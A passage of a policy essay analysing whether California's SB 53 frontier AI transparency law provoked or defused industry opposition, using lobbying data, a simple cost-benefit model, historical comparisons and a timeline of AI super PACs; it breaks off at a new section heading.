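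SB 53 split the industry, but unevenly. Anthropic was the first large AI company to back it, according to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster. OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* notes that two major technology trade groups, CTA and Chamber for Progress, were lobbying against the bill at the time. One company's support can still matter a great deal, because lobbyists have trouble persuading legislators that a bill is unworkable when a company it covers says it already does what the bill requires.

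Anthropic is an unusual defector, however. In the same endorsement, it asked that developers give more detail about their tests, that regulators have the power to update the rules, and that attention be paid to powerful models the computing threshold might miss. Anthropic evidently sees some benefit in stricter rules, so its *D* is smaller than its competitors' and may even be negative. To a company that does fear stricter rules, this list looks like a draft of the next bill, so the endorsement that divided the industry also provided some evidence for the first-step argument.

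### Money already spent

Paul Pierson's 1993 article *When Effect Becomes Cause* is the usual starting point for the idea that a policy can make itself hard to repeal. Pierson argued that a policy changes later politics by giving people resources and incentives, and by shaping how they understand the world and their own interests. Over time, people make commitments that assume the policy will continue, which makes it hard to reverse. Public pensions are the standard example. Today's workers pay for today's retirees, so switching to private savings would require one generation to pay twice, once for its parents' retirement and once for its own. The pension system also has millions of recipients who vote.

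For a frontier developer, the comparable commitment is the cost of setting up compliance. It has to write a framework, open an internal reporting channel, and train people to spot and report incidents. Defeating the bill saves both the setup cost and the yearly cost of compliance, while repealing the law a year later saves only the future yearly costs. Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on December 19, 2025, and would not recover what it spent on that if the law were repealed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that it was the first major AI company to publish such a plan.

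The lock-in is weak because complying with the law costs little. If *F* is a few million dollars, having already spent it will hardly affect whether a company worth hundreds of billions supports repeal. Having spent it also doesn't change *pD*, which was most of the reason to fight the law. SB 53 also has no group like the pensioners to defend it. The public benefits from fewer disasters, but few people would notice if the law were repealed.

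Patashnik raises another problem with Pierson's theory. Scholars developed it when American parties were less polarized and competed less intensely, which helped new programs settle in after enactment. The literature therefore emphasized policies that built support for themselves. A law that would have become uncontroversial in 1975 might still be contested today.

The effect on how people see oversight is harder to measure and may matter more. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) described the act as establishing state-level oversight of advanced AI. After a few years of routine filings, opponents may have to explain why AI companies should stop sending risk reports to a state, whereas before 2026 advocates had to explain why companies should start. Advocates usually mean this when they say that a law makes oversight normal. The shift seems plausible, but one year is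 too short to tell whether it is happening.

### Better evidence and failed forecasts

The working group wanted laws that produce information. Bommasani and colleagues thought the science of evaluating AI systems was too immature to settle many policy questions, so they recommended "evidence-generating policy" to inform later decisions. They also argued, from the history of the internet, that early design choices shape a technology's governance for a long time. On this reasoning, legislators would learn from incident reports which risks are real and could base the next bill on that evidence. Opponents would then find it harder to dismiss the harms as hypothetical.

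But the reports could help either side. If several years of filings contain nothing alarming, opponents of further regulation will cite them. Alarming filings could lead to stricter rules. The Reason Foundation worries that the filings could also become a formality. Large developers must file quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed, and the state may never learn much from them. The foundation suggests that legislators might then conclude that transparency had failed and adopt stricter rules. Only reassuring reports would clearly help a company that wants no further regulation, so a wary company might prefer to have no reporting requirement.

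A related hope is that when opponents forecast ruin and it does not come, legislators will discount their next forecast. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, he claimed that California had already proven it could regulate AI while the industry thrived. The Office of the Governor of California, in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state. The law had not yet taken effect, so the count cannot measure its impact, but it does give a baseline for checking later whether companies left.

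The car industry has a much longer record of such forecasts. A Stanford University account of California's fight over vehicle emissions describes warnings by automotive engineers that proved significantly exaggerated. Decades later, two senior Trump administration officials similarly claimed that freezing federal emissions rules would give buyers cheaper cars. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Time for a U-Turn* (2017), accuses carmakers of consistently fighting safety and environmental rules even though they met every one that the federal government set. It is an advocacy group and chose its cases accordingly, but the pattern it describes counts against this part of the inoculation view. Carmakers kept making the forecasts, presumably because they still persuaded some people. Legislators may have believed them less each time, since many of the rules did pass.

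SB 53 is also a poor test of whether opponents' forecasts failed, because the most prominent warning concerned later laws. OpenAI cited California's environmental review act as an example of how a simple requirement can grow, and a quiet first year can't refute that. If California does tighten the law, opponents will say they were right.

### One rulebook instead of fifty

Opponents of state AI laws often complain that companies will have to follow fifty different sets of rules. The Reason Foundation, which otherwise liked SB 53, shared this concern. At the time, New York's RAISE Act bill used the same computing threshold as California but added tests based on training cost, and it covered some models that cost as little as $5 million to build. A Michigan bill had no computing threshold and covered any developer that had spent $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single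 model. The think tank wanted states to adopt one definition and thought SB 53 might serve as the template.

Wiener also dislikes the idea of fifty different sets of rules. He thinks it would be arrogant for California to tell other states to copy its law, but he wants states to coordinate to keep their rules consistent. If several states adopt the same duties, a company can write one framework and file it in all of them, which greatly weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

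There are two problems with this. First, Utah's HB 286 used SB 53's thresholds, and the White House opposed it anyway. Second, some critics object to any state regulating the training of frontier models, however uniform the rules. On the podcast, Rozenshtein said he was happy for states to regulate data centers or the use of AI in renting and hiring. But he thought that how a company builds its next model affects Minnesotans as much as Californians, and that Congress exists to decide such questions, so even fifty identical state laws would not satisfy him.

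The same pressure might produce a federal law. Elliott, Ackerman and Millian made the classic version of this argument in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985) to explain why Congress passed air pollution laws in the 1960s, before environmentalists had much of a national lobby. They argued that environmentalists had won in some states and cities, so carmakers and soft-coal producers faced inconsistent rules that were getting stricter. In their account, these industries were strong enough to block any federal law but asked for one because it looked better than the state and local rules.

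Axios, in *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), also expected SB 53 to prompt other states to act and those states to pressure Congress. Newsom wrote in his signing message that California was pressing the federal government to act. If Congress adopted standards that "maintain or exceed" SB 53's protections, he wanted the state to align its law with them.

That condition matters because industry usually asks for a federal ceiling on state rules. The Clean Air Act bars states from setting vehicle emissions standards that differ from the federal ones. Noblin (2019) explains in *Engine Manufacturers Association, et al. v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* that Congress did this to spare the car industry from varying state standards. California got an exception. According to Stanford University, Detroit carmakers tried and failed to rein in the state in 1967, and that fight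 led to the federal waiver for California's stricter standards.

Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, disputes that industry mainly wanted uniformity. He argues that heavily developed states were already regulating their own pollution effectively by 1970. Industry and labor in those states then supported federal minimum standards because these would also bind less developed states competing with them for factories. Anthropic's wish for a level playing field reflects the same motive, which leads to a federal floor. Johnston's theory also explains why Congress has not passed a climate law, since most states would lose from one.

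His account fits AI less well. Wiener describes SB 53 as applying to companies that do business in California, so a developer can't escape it by training in Texas. California companies therefore don't need a federal floor to bind their American rivals. Their remaining reason to want a federal law is uniformity, which a ceiling provides.

Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that he would welcome a good federal law but feared a bare-bones one that preempted state laws. He had seen attempts to preempt state rules without setting any federal ones. Under Ajit Pai, the Federal Communications Commission dropped its net neutrality rules, which had required internet providers to treat all traffic alike, and tried to stop states from writing their own. A court overturned the ban on state rules. California passed its own net neutrality and data privacy laws in 2018. Both survived, but seven years later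 Congress had not passed a federal version of either.

The federalization theory doesn't clearly support the inoculation view. It predicts that companies will stop opposing all regulation and start asking for a federal law. If they ask for a weak law that bars states from setting stricter rules, then the state's win has provoked counter-mobilization, as the lightning-rod view predicts.

### Mild rules first, strict rules later

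Climate policy research has a more developed theory of starting small. In *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency* (2018), Pahle and colleagues argued, using Germany and California as examples, that governments can order their policies so that the early ones remove barriers to stricter ones. Subsidies for solar panels, for example, make the panels cheaper and create companies that profit from clean energy, so a later carbon price costs less and has more supporters. On this theory, a mild policy helps only if it removes a particular barrier. SB 53 could reduce legislators' ignorance about AI risks, but it does much less to make safety cheaper or to create an industry that profits from it.

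The European Union's emissions trading scheme followed such a sequence. It caps total emissions from power plants, factories and other large polluters, and companies trade permits under the cap. When it began in 2005, the cap was loose and most companies received their permits free. Governments then tightened the cap and sold more of the permits, and in 2013 auctions became the main way of distributing them.

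Genovese and Tvinnereim (2018), in *Who Opposes Climate Regulation?*, asked how companies felt about this. They expected the biggest polluters to like the lenient stage, because free permits were a form of subsidy and the scheme kept harsher rules away, but also to worry most about what came next. They used answers from 2009 to 2013 to an annual online survey by Thomson Reuters Point Carbon, which invited every company the scheme covered. Because the survey was confidential, they could not analyze individual companies, so they averaged each year's answers from companies in the same country, sector and emissions band.

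Genovese and Tvinnereim used companies' answers to five questions. Three asked whether the scheme was a cost-efficient way to cut emissions, whether it was a mature market, and whether it had reduced the company's own emissions. The other two asked how much the long-term carbon price affected investment in the company's industry and whether the company had considered moving production abroad because of carbon costs. A factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that move together, produced two dimensions, satisfaction with the scheme as it stood and concern about its future costs. They then tested whether emissions predicted a company's score on each, controlling for labor costs, national wealth, government ideology, and differences between countries and years.

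| | Satisfaction with the current scheme | Concern about future costs |
|---|---|---|
| Company emits over 1 million tonnes a year | +0.58 | +0.53 |
| Company's sector has high emissions | +0.45 | −0.35 |

All four results are statistically significant, on 362 observations, but the scores have no natural unit and the models explain only about 17 percent of the variation. The biggest polluters were the most satisfied with the mild scheme and the most concerned about a strict one. Companies in high-emission sectors were less concerned, probably because many of them could not leave. One respondent from the power sector wrote, "Power production can't move." Ratings of the scheme's efficiency and maturity fell in 2013, when auctions became the main source of permits, and fell most among high emitters.

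This supports the first half of the inoculation view, that companies tolerate a rule while it is lenient. But it is evidence against the idea that tolerating a lenient rule makes them more relaxed about a stricter one, because the companies that liked the early scheme most were the ones considering leaving.

The study measured attitudes, and a company that considers moving a factory is not necessarily lobbying. The answers cover only five years and do not follow the same companies over time. The description of the coding is also confusing. On the relocation question, an answer of 4 means that the company had not considered moving, yet the stated rule counts every answer above 1 as considering it. This may be a slip in the write-up, and the results were consistent when Genovese and Tvinnereim left the question out.

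They also chose not to study whether companies wanted to abolish the scheme, because they thought abolition was unrealistic. That is a pity, since repeal matters most in the American argument. But that judgment, made by two scholars of the scheme's politics thirteen years after its launch, is a small piece of evidence for entrenchment.

The scheme also had supporters outside the companies it regulated. In 2013, 89 respondents from banks, consultancies and other companies outside the scheme rated its cost-effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.0 for 185 respondents from companies inside it. Carbon trading creates work for traders and consultants, while a disclosure law creates some work for auditors and evaluators but none for traders, because safety frameworks are not traded.

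The comparison with SB 53 favors the inoculation view, because the early European scheme gave big polluters windfall profits, while SB 53 gives AI companies at most some public trust and a constraint on their rivals. If polluters who were making money from a mild rule still dreaded the strict version, AI companies probably will too.

### Whether acceptance costs too much

A critic could grant most of this and still object that mild laws disarm the supporters of regulation instead of its opponents. On this view, companies accept mild laws because they satisfy the public's demand for action and so keep stronger laws from passing. In the terms used above, the critic is claiming that *p* is negative and that the companies know it.

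The European evidence gives this objection some support. Genovese and Tvinnereim concluded that the more polluting companies had embraced regulation only at its lowest price, and they warned of capture, in which companies come to control the rules that cover them. Genovese (2020), in *Market responses to global governance*, tested a related idea and found that whether financial markets rewarded major European companies with free permits depended on what negotiators decided at United Nations climate talks. She argues that companies under a lax domestic rule can profit from international agreements that help keep it lax. Such companies might defend a mild rule as hard against improvement as against repeal.

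Narrow laws could similarly reduce public demand for regulation. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. They write that careful policy can calm the most worried. If it does, legislators will hear from fewer of them. Three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener said that he had no specific plans for AI legislation in 2026, although he expected his colleagues to be active. One legislator's plans are weak evidence, but they are what we would expect early on if the law had satisfied demand. Experiments have tested the closely related question of whether companies' voluntary pledges reduce public demand for legislation.

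A mild law can also weaken without anyone repealing it. The Reason Foundation notes that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, so a fixed computing threshold gradually stops corresponding to the intended capability. At that rate, developers four years from now could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and SB 53 would not cover the new model. Larger training runs will bring other models over the threshold, but opponents who want a weaker law may only have to stop the legislature from updating it.

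The best reply is that SB 53 did not displace the stronger law, SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. KQED reports in *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* that prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi, had been nervous about SB 1047. Defenders of SB 53 also point to the parts of the law that allow it to grow, such as the annual recommendations on updating its definitions. Anthropic called the act a strong foundation and asked for more.

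This reply weakens the claim that the law disarms opponents. A company that fears stricter rules is right to worry about SB 53 if the law is a foundation for them, and can relax if nothing more follows, but then the critic is right. Both sides can be content with the same law only if they disagree about where it leads, or if the companies that matter most would accept what comes next. Anthropic might accept further rules, since it has published a list of changes it would like. How other companies respond when a legislature proposes one of those changes will show whether they would too.

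## Where the views part, and a third view: opposition follows the stakes

The lightning-rod and inoculation views share the assumption that a modest law changes what opponents do next. People who hold the stakes view doubt that it changes much. They think companies organize against regulation because AI is worth more each year and because legislators keep introducing bills that could cost the companies money. On this view, the same companies would have hired the same lobbyists at about the same time if Newsom had vetoed SB 53. The fight over SB 1047 somewhat supports this view, because companies lobbied hard against a bill that never became law. At the time, Pluribus News described AI as the new battlefront in tech regulation and said the industry could soon be worth a trillion dollars.

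In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, makes a version of the argument from inside the AI safety movement. He asks which developments could leave governments unable to restrain AI later. One is the growing political and economic power of AI companies. The people who rise to lead these companies tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and expect enormous personal rewards from it, so he expects them to lobby against restraint much as they already lobby against regulation. He adds that they may use their own AI systems to sway the public. This argument doesn't depend on whether a state has passed a disclosure law. Barnett thinks company influence is reversible, but that society's growing dependence on AI would be difficult to undo.

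### Money at stake and bills pending

Lobbying records fit this view fairly well. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counts the federal lobbyists whose disclosures mentioned AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers. It was written for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules. The count was about 1,300 a year from 2020 to 2022, then rose to 2,210 in 2023, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025, when it was more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The number of clients rose from 304 in 2022 to 1,024 in 2025. The rise began two years before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law cannot have started it.

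Not all of these lobbyists oppose regulation. Unions, universities and advocacy groups accounted for 18 percent of the lobbying relationships that Tanglis and O'Grady counted in 2025. Most of the corporate clients were outside the software industry, and some of them may want more rules for AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, health care, law and the media among the established interests that AI could threaten and that might try to sway a regulator. More organizations therefore care about AI policy, but only some of the growth in lobbying is organized opposition.

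AI lobbying spending also reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, lobbying firms' AI revenue was 36 percent higher than a year earlier and more than 100 clients hired lobbyists for the first time. The new clients' concerns included data centers and copyright as well as AI safety.

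We can't tell from these figures whether lobbyists came because AI had become valuable or because legislators had started paying attention to it, since both happened at once. *Drawing Lobbyists to Washington* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2005) compared similar explanations across dozens of policy areas. It matched the lobbying reports that organizations filed from 1996 to 2000 with the number of congressional hearings, federal spending and the number of firms in each area. In the simplest model, each additional hearing in a year was associated with about one and a half more reports from organizations that lobbied for themselves and three more from hired lobbyists. After accounting for earlier lobbying in the same area, hearings still made a difference, but the number of firms did not.

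That supports the part of the stakes view about pending bills more than the part about money, though not decisively. The fullest model of same-year hearings rests on 42 observations, and its result for organizations lobbying for themselves is only marginally significant. The number of firms is also a poor measure of the money at stake in an industry with a few giants. A follow-up, *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* (Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues, 2009), found that economic trends mattered as well as government activity, and that much lobbying responds to regulations rather than budgets.

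If government attention draws lobbyists, the stakes and lightning-rod views are closer than they seem. A law in California can lead to hearings in New York and Washington, which give lobbyists a reason to show up. The stakes view therefore requires that most of the pending bills would have existed without SB 53. They probably would have, since few of the state AI bills introduced in 2025 concerned AI safety. But state legislation as a whole did draw lobbyists. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) attributes the lobbying boom to debates about AI regulation and names federal preemption of state rules as a dominant subject in 2025. Companies would have had little reason to lobby for preemption if no state had been writing rules.

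### One model for all three views

Suppose that the opponents of AI regulation, acting together, are deciding whether to build a national campaign. The campaign would cost *F*, and it would have a chance *q* of defeating the rules they dislike. One of those is a modest rule that imposes a burden *L* on them. The other is a stricter rule that they fear, which would impose a burden *B* and has a chance *p* of following. They organize when

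*q*(*L* + *pB*) > *F*.

*L* and *B* play the same roles for the whole group that *c* and *D* played for a single company in the earlier first-step argument. There, *p* was only the amount by which the mild law raised the chance of a strict one. Here, *p* is the total chance of a strict rule, because a campaign can fight that rule whether or not the mild law led to it.

In this invented example, a campaign costs $100 million and has a 0.3 chance of success, the modest rule would cost $5 million, and the stricter rule would cost $2 billion. If *p*, the chance that the modest rule leads to the stricter one, is 0.10, the expected gain from campaigning is 0.3 × ($5 million + $200 million), or $61.5 million, which is less than the campaign costs, so opponents don't organize. They organize once *p* passes about 0.16.

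| Change from the starting point | *L* | *p* | *B* | Expected gain | Do they organize? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5m | 0.10 | $2bn | $61.5m | No |
| Stricter rule twice as likely | $5m | 0.20 | $2bn | $121.5m | Yes |
| Stricter rule twice as costly | $5m | 0.10 | $4bn | $121.5m | Yes |
| Modest rule twice as costly | $10m | 0.10 | $2bn | $63m | No |

Suppose a state passes a modest law and a $100 million campaign against AI regulation starts a year later. On the lightning-rod view, the law doubled *p*. On the stakes view, *p* stayed the same, but the AI business doubled in size, so the stricter rule would now cost twice as much. The opponents' expected gain is $121.5 million in both accounts. The campaign is also consistent with the inoculation view. On that view, *p* would have reached 0.30 without the law, because the public would still have been demanding action, and the opponents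 would have fought harder because they had $181.5 million to gain. Opposition that appears after a law passes therefore does not by itself show which view is right.

The three accounts differ mostly over what enactment does to *p*. The lightning-rod view holds that it raises *p*, the inoculation view that it lowers *p*, and the stakes view that it leaves *p* about where it was. Enactment may also change the other terms, though they matter less. A signed law is an easier target than a bill, which may lower *F* or raise *q*. A law that only asks companies to do what they already do may be harder to attack, which would lower *q*. With *p* at 0.20, the opponents do not organize if *q* falls below about 0.25.

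### What the model leaves out

The opponents in the model act as one, but real companies have to decide who pays. If a campaign defeats a rule, every developer benefits, including those that paid nothing. A company that would get half the total gain should pay for the campaign alone only if *p* is above about 0.33, twice the threshold for the group. The economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups can overcome this free-riding problem if one member's own gain is large enough. Frontier AI has few companies and very large sums at stake, so free-riding probably delays opposition less than it would among thousands of small firms.

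The model also leaves out companies that gain from a rule, as Anthropic might from a law that binds its rivals. Such companies may stay out of the campaign or fund the other side, which lowers *q*. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* claims that in recent decades the technology industry has been remarkably unlikely to lobby for rules that would protect it from competition. If that is still true, Anthropic is an exception, and treating the industry as united makes the model only slightly wrong.

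A third omission is time. Most of *F* goes on setting up the organization, so the next campaign is cheaper. If it costs another $20 million instead of $100 million, opponents will fight whenever *p* is above about 0.03. Consistent with this, Leech and colleagues found that the amount of lobbying in one period strongly predicted the amount in the next. *Business of America is Lobbying* (2012) observes that the growth of corporate lobbying in the 1970s made sense as a response to new regulation, but that the overall growth has no obvious explanation. So even a small provocation could have lasting effects if it led opponents to organize. The lightning-rod view is right about SB 53 only if the law did this.

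The invented value of *F* is at least realistic for a national election campaign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reports that Silicon Valley executives and investors put more than $100 million into a pro-industry super PAC. Hiring a lobbyist to oppose one state bill costs far less, so we should expect that kind of opposition at much lower values of *p*.

Opponents may not need to spend money to influence politicians. danieleth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, points out that politicians already knew AI companies could spend heavily on elections and had presumably taken the threat into account. If so, a quiet year after a law passes may mean the threat was working rather than that opponents had accepted the law.

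### Three questions for the record

The model suggests three questions that we can put to the evidence.

Opponents would have organized anyway if the value of AI and the number of pending bills had already pushed the expected gain past *F*, or were about to. The evidence on this includes the dates of the main campaigns and what the campaigners said they were reacting to.

In the example, whether narrowing a law prevents a campaign against it depends on *p*. With *p* at 0.10, a rule has to cost opponents more than about $133 million to set off a campaign, so a broad law could provoke one and a disclosure law could not. But if *p* is already above about 0.17, even a rule that cost opponents nothing would meet a campaign, so making the law cheaper would not prevent one.

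Whether the first rule makes the next one easier to pass is the question closest to *p* itself, because we can see whether stricter bills followed, whether they passed, and how much legislators cut from them.

| Question | Lightning-rod view | Inoculation view | Stakes view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would opponents have organized anyway? | No, or later and on a smaller scale | Yes, and more strongly, because demand for strict rules would have kept growing | Yes, at about the same time and on the same scale |
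| Does narrowness reduce attack? | Very little, because opponents fear the law that comes next | Yes, and attacks on a narrow law fade as people get used to it | Only because a narrow law costs less, and attacks still grow as AI becomes more valuable |
| Does the first rule ease the next? | No, the next bill faces an opposition that is already organized | Yes, the next bill passes more easily and other states copy the first | It makes little difference |

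Some results would fit both the inoculation view and the stakes view, such as broad laws drawing more lawsuits and repeal bills than narrow ones. To tell the views apart, we would have to watch a single narrow law for several years while the industry grows. Attacks on the law should taper off if the inoculation view is right and increase if the stakes view is right.

Timing evidence has a similar weakness. If opponents organized before any state had a law, that seems to count against the lightning-rod view, but its defenders can reply that companies saw the laws coming. The reply is reasonable for a bill that was about to pass. But if they extend it to every bill that anyone might someday propose, their view becomes the same as the stakes view.

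### Experiments on gay rights

Experiments have tested whether a political win turns people against the winners, though not on AI. Before the US Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in 2015, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and others worried publicly about a backlash. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes, Incantalupo and Smith, 2015) tested whether such backlashes happen, defining one as a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion against a policy or group, in response to an event that threatens the status quo.

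They recruited 2,402 people over twelve days through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each person one of four news stories at random. In one story a court had legalized gay marriage in Oregon, and in another the state legislature had. The third was about a gay pride parade, and the fourth, for the control group, was about gun control. The respondents then said how warmly they felt toward gays and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage, and how important the issue was to them.

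People who read about the court or the legislature did not give more hostile answers than the control group, as they should have if legal advances cause a backlash. The researchers also found no backlash among evangelical Christians or conservatives who favor social hierarchy, two of the groups they had thought most likely to react. An invented story might be too weak to anger anyone, so they also used a real event. In June 2013 the Supreme Court decided two prominent cases in favor of same-sex marriage, and in the following days the researchers gave the control version of the survey to a new sample. *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (2016) reports that the differences from the earlier answers were tiny.

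Mechanical Turk users are not a representative sample of Americans, and a survey taken a few days after a ruling can't detect anger that builds over months. The researchers partly addressed both problems by checking other large surveys. Earlier studies found that the public became less favorable to legal gay relationships after some court rulings, including *Lawrence v. Texas* in 2003, so a short-lived reaction is possible. But all of this evidence is about public opinion, and the researchers said that elites or interest groups might react where the public does not.

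Bishin, Hayes and colleagues examined organized groups in a later paper, *Elite Mobilization* (2020), which argues that a small group of committed opponents organized what journalists called a classic backlash in Iowa. The state's Supreme Court legalized gay marriage in 2009, and in November 2010 voters removed three of its justices, the first to lose such a vote in the 48 years that Iowa had held them. The campaign against the justices raised $990,851 from six contributions, and about 1 percent of the money came from inside Iowa. In the same election, the challenger for governor had 13,995 donors who gave $630 on average, and three-quarters of his money came from within the state.

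The voting results point the same way. The justices' names were on the back of the ballot, so campaigners told religious conservatives to turn it over. Between 2002 and 2010, the share of voters who skipped the judicial races fell most in counties with many evangelical church members. Changes in overall turnout made no detectable difference. Meanwhile, support for gay marriage in Iowa rose from about 27 percent around the time of the ruling to about 36 percent by March 2011.

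This is good evidence against a mass backlash, but in the debate about AI rules, the Iowa campaign would count as counter-mobilization. After a court changed the law, organized opponents spent nearly $1 million to punish the judges. The organizations had existed for decades before the ruling, which fits the stakes view. But the ruling seems to have determined where they spent this money, which fits the lightning-rod view. In the contested judicial elections that Bishin and colleagues examined from 2010 to 2014, gay marriage was the main issue only in Iowa. The national groups behind the campaign also had another reason to respond, since a visible threat helped them raise money and recruit supporters. Bishin and colleagues admit that decisive tests are hard to find, because outsiders rarely see how such groups make decisions.

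An AI company can calculate what a rule would cost, hire lobbyists and donate to campaigns even while voters favor regulation, as danieleth says polls consistently show they do. Patashnik thinks backlashes usually combine pressure from above and below and are rarely "wholly organic or completely contrived", but opposition to SB 53 had little popular support. A poll showing that Californians still liked the law would therefore be almost no evidence about whether it had provoked the industry.

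The donor test from Iowa does not settle the matter either. The AI industry consists of a few rich companies, so we would expect few donors, large checks and out-of-state money on all three views. The dates of the donations are more useful, since money committed before a law existed can't be a response to its enactment.

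## When did the American opposition organize?

By the time Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, opponents of AI regulation had defeated a stronger California bill, gotten a moratorium on state AI laws through the US House of Representatives, and promised about $100 million for the next elections. SB 53's enactment cannot have caused any of that, but an earlier law or the prospect of SB 53 might have.

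### From SB 1047 to the super PACs

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm with large investments in AI start-ups, entered electoral politics before there was a frontier safety bill. In December 2023, two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz announced that it would fund candidates who shared its optimism about technology and oppose those who did not.

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to test for catastrophic capabilities and keep the ability to shut a model down. The opposition was much wider than the companies the bill covered. The California Chamber of Commerce and trade groups such as TechNet registered against it alongside the big labs. Investors also opposed it, although few of the start-ups they fund would have reached the threshold. They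 argued that developers afraid of being sued would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, and that many start-ups build on these models.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, exactly a year before he signed its successor. The veto did not end the opposition, which suggests that opponents were not only reacting to a law. Eight months later, on May 22, 2025, the House passed a budget bill that contained the moratorium on state AI laws. But the 215 to 214 vote was mostly about taxes and spending, and at least one Republican who voted yes, Marjorie Taylor Greene, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill.

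The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. That margin understates the moratorium's support, because Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The White House kept looking for ways to limit state AI laws.

Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry super PAC, started less than two months after that vote. It announced about $100 million in backing, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. Its main donors were Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Meta announced a committee for California elections the same month, and in September it announced the American Technology Excellence Project, a national committee for state races.

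| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Andreessen Horowitz says it will fund candidates |
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| May 2024 | Colorado enacts a broad AI law |
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| May 2025 | The House passes the moratorium |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act, a frontier safety bill |
| July 2025 | The Senate removes the moratorium |
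| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches, and Meta announces its California committee |
| September 2025 | Meta announces its national committee, and days later Newsom signs SB 53 |

The founders cited state legislation in general as their reason for organizing. Leading the Future's two leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, complained of a patchwork of state rules. Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* (2026) describes the group's goal as a Congress that will write one set of AI rules and override the states. The group's nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, opposes state regulation and has urged Congress to adopt the White House framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. Meta objected to inconsistent state rules and, in California, to the regulatory climate in Sacramento.

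The timing fits the stated objection to fifty different sets of state rules. Congress had just refused to override the states, so the obvious next step for anyone who wanted preemption was to help elect a Congress that would support it. The stated objection may still not be the real one, because a company that wants no rules at all also has reason to complain about fifty sets of them.

The crypto industry also provided an example to follow. Vlasto had advised Fairshake, the industry's super PAC, and the news site NOTUS reports that crypto super PACs spent more than $130 million in the 2024 general elections and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. A major bill on stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency, then became law, according to Rep. Lieu's office. An AI investor watching this would have learned that such a campaign could work and whom to hire to run it. In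 the earlier model's terms, the crypto campaign raised *q*, the chance of success, and lowered *F*, the cost of organizing. Neither change depends on what AI laws any state had passed.

### Was it Colorado?

A defender of the lightning-rod view can answer that Colorado had enacted an AI law before SB 53, in May 2024. That law was aimed mainly at discrimination by automated systems, and the industry disliked it intensely. The opposition of 2025 may have been a reaction to it, in which case the advocates of SB 53 entered a dispute that Colorado's law had started.

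Some of this must be right, since the moratorium would have stopped Colorado from enforcing its law. But while the law could have enlarged the opposition, it can't have started it, because Horowitz's announcement came five months before Colorado acted and the SB 1047 fight was already under way by then.

The reply is also weak because Colorado's law put duties on a great many businesses, so it was not a modest win. If the law did provoke the industry, that is evidence that broad laws provoke opposition, which is consistent with the inoculation view.

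President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is a better candidate. It required reports from developers of the largest models and came two months before Horowitz's announcement. But Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the committees founded that summer were not trying to get rid of it.

The prospect of SB 53 is harder to rule out as a cause. Wiener's bill was moving through the legislature when Leading the Future launched, and it had passed both houses when Meta announced its national committee. But it was one of more than a thousand AI bills in the states that year, and groups rarely raise $100 million in the few weeks between a bill's amendment and its final vote, so the donors had probably committed before they knew what SB 53 would require.

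The signing of SB 53 might still have made the opposition bigger, but it probably accounts for little of the money raised. Leading the Future and its affiliates said by April 2026 that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). If the group had about $100 million behind it at launch, around 70 percent of that total predates SB 53. The remaining $40 million or so arrived as an election approached, when super PACs raise money anyway.

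The group announced those totals itself. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network claimed $125 million for the second half of 2025, while its main committee's federal filing showed $50.3 million. Some of the difference may be pledges or money given to affiliates. The announced sums are good evidence of what the donors intended and when, but weaker evidence of what they had paid.

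### The campaign against Alex Bores

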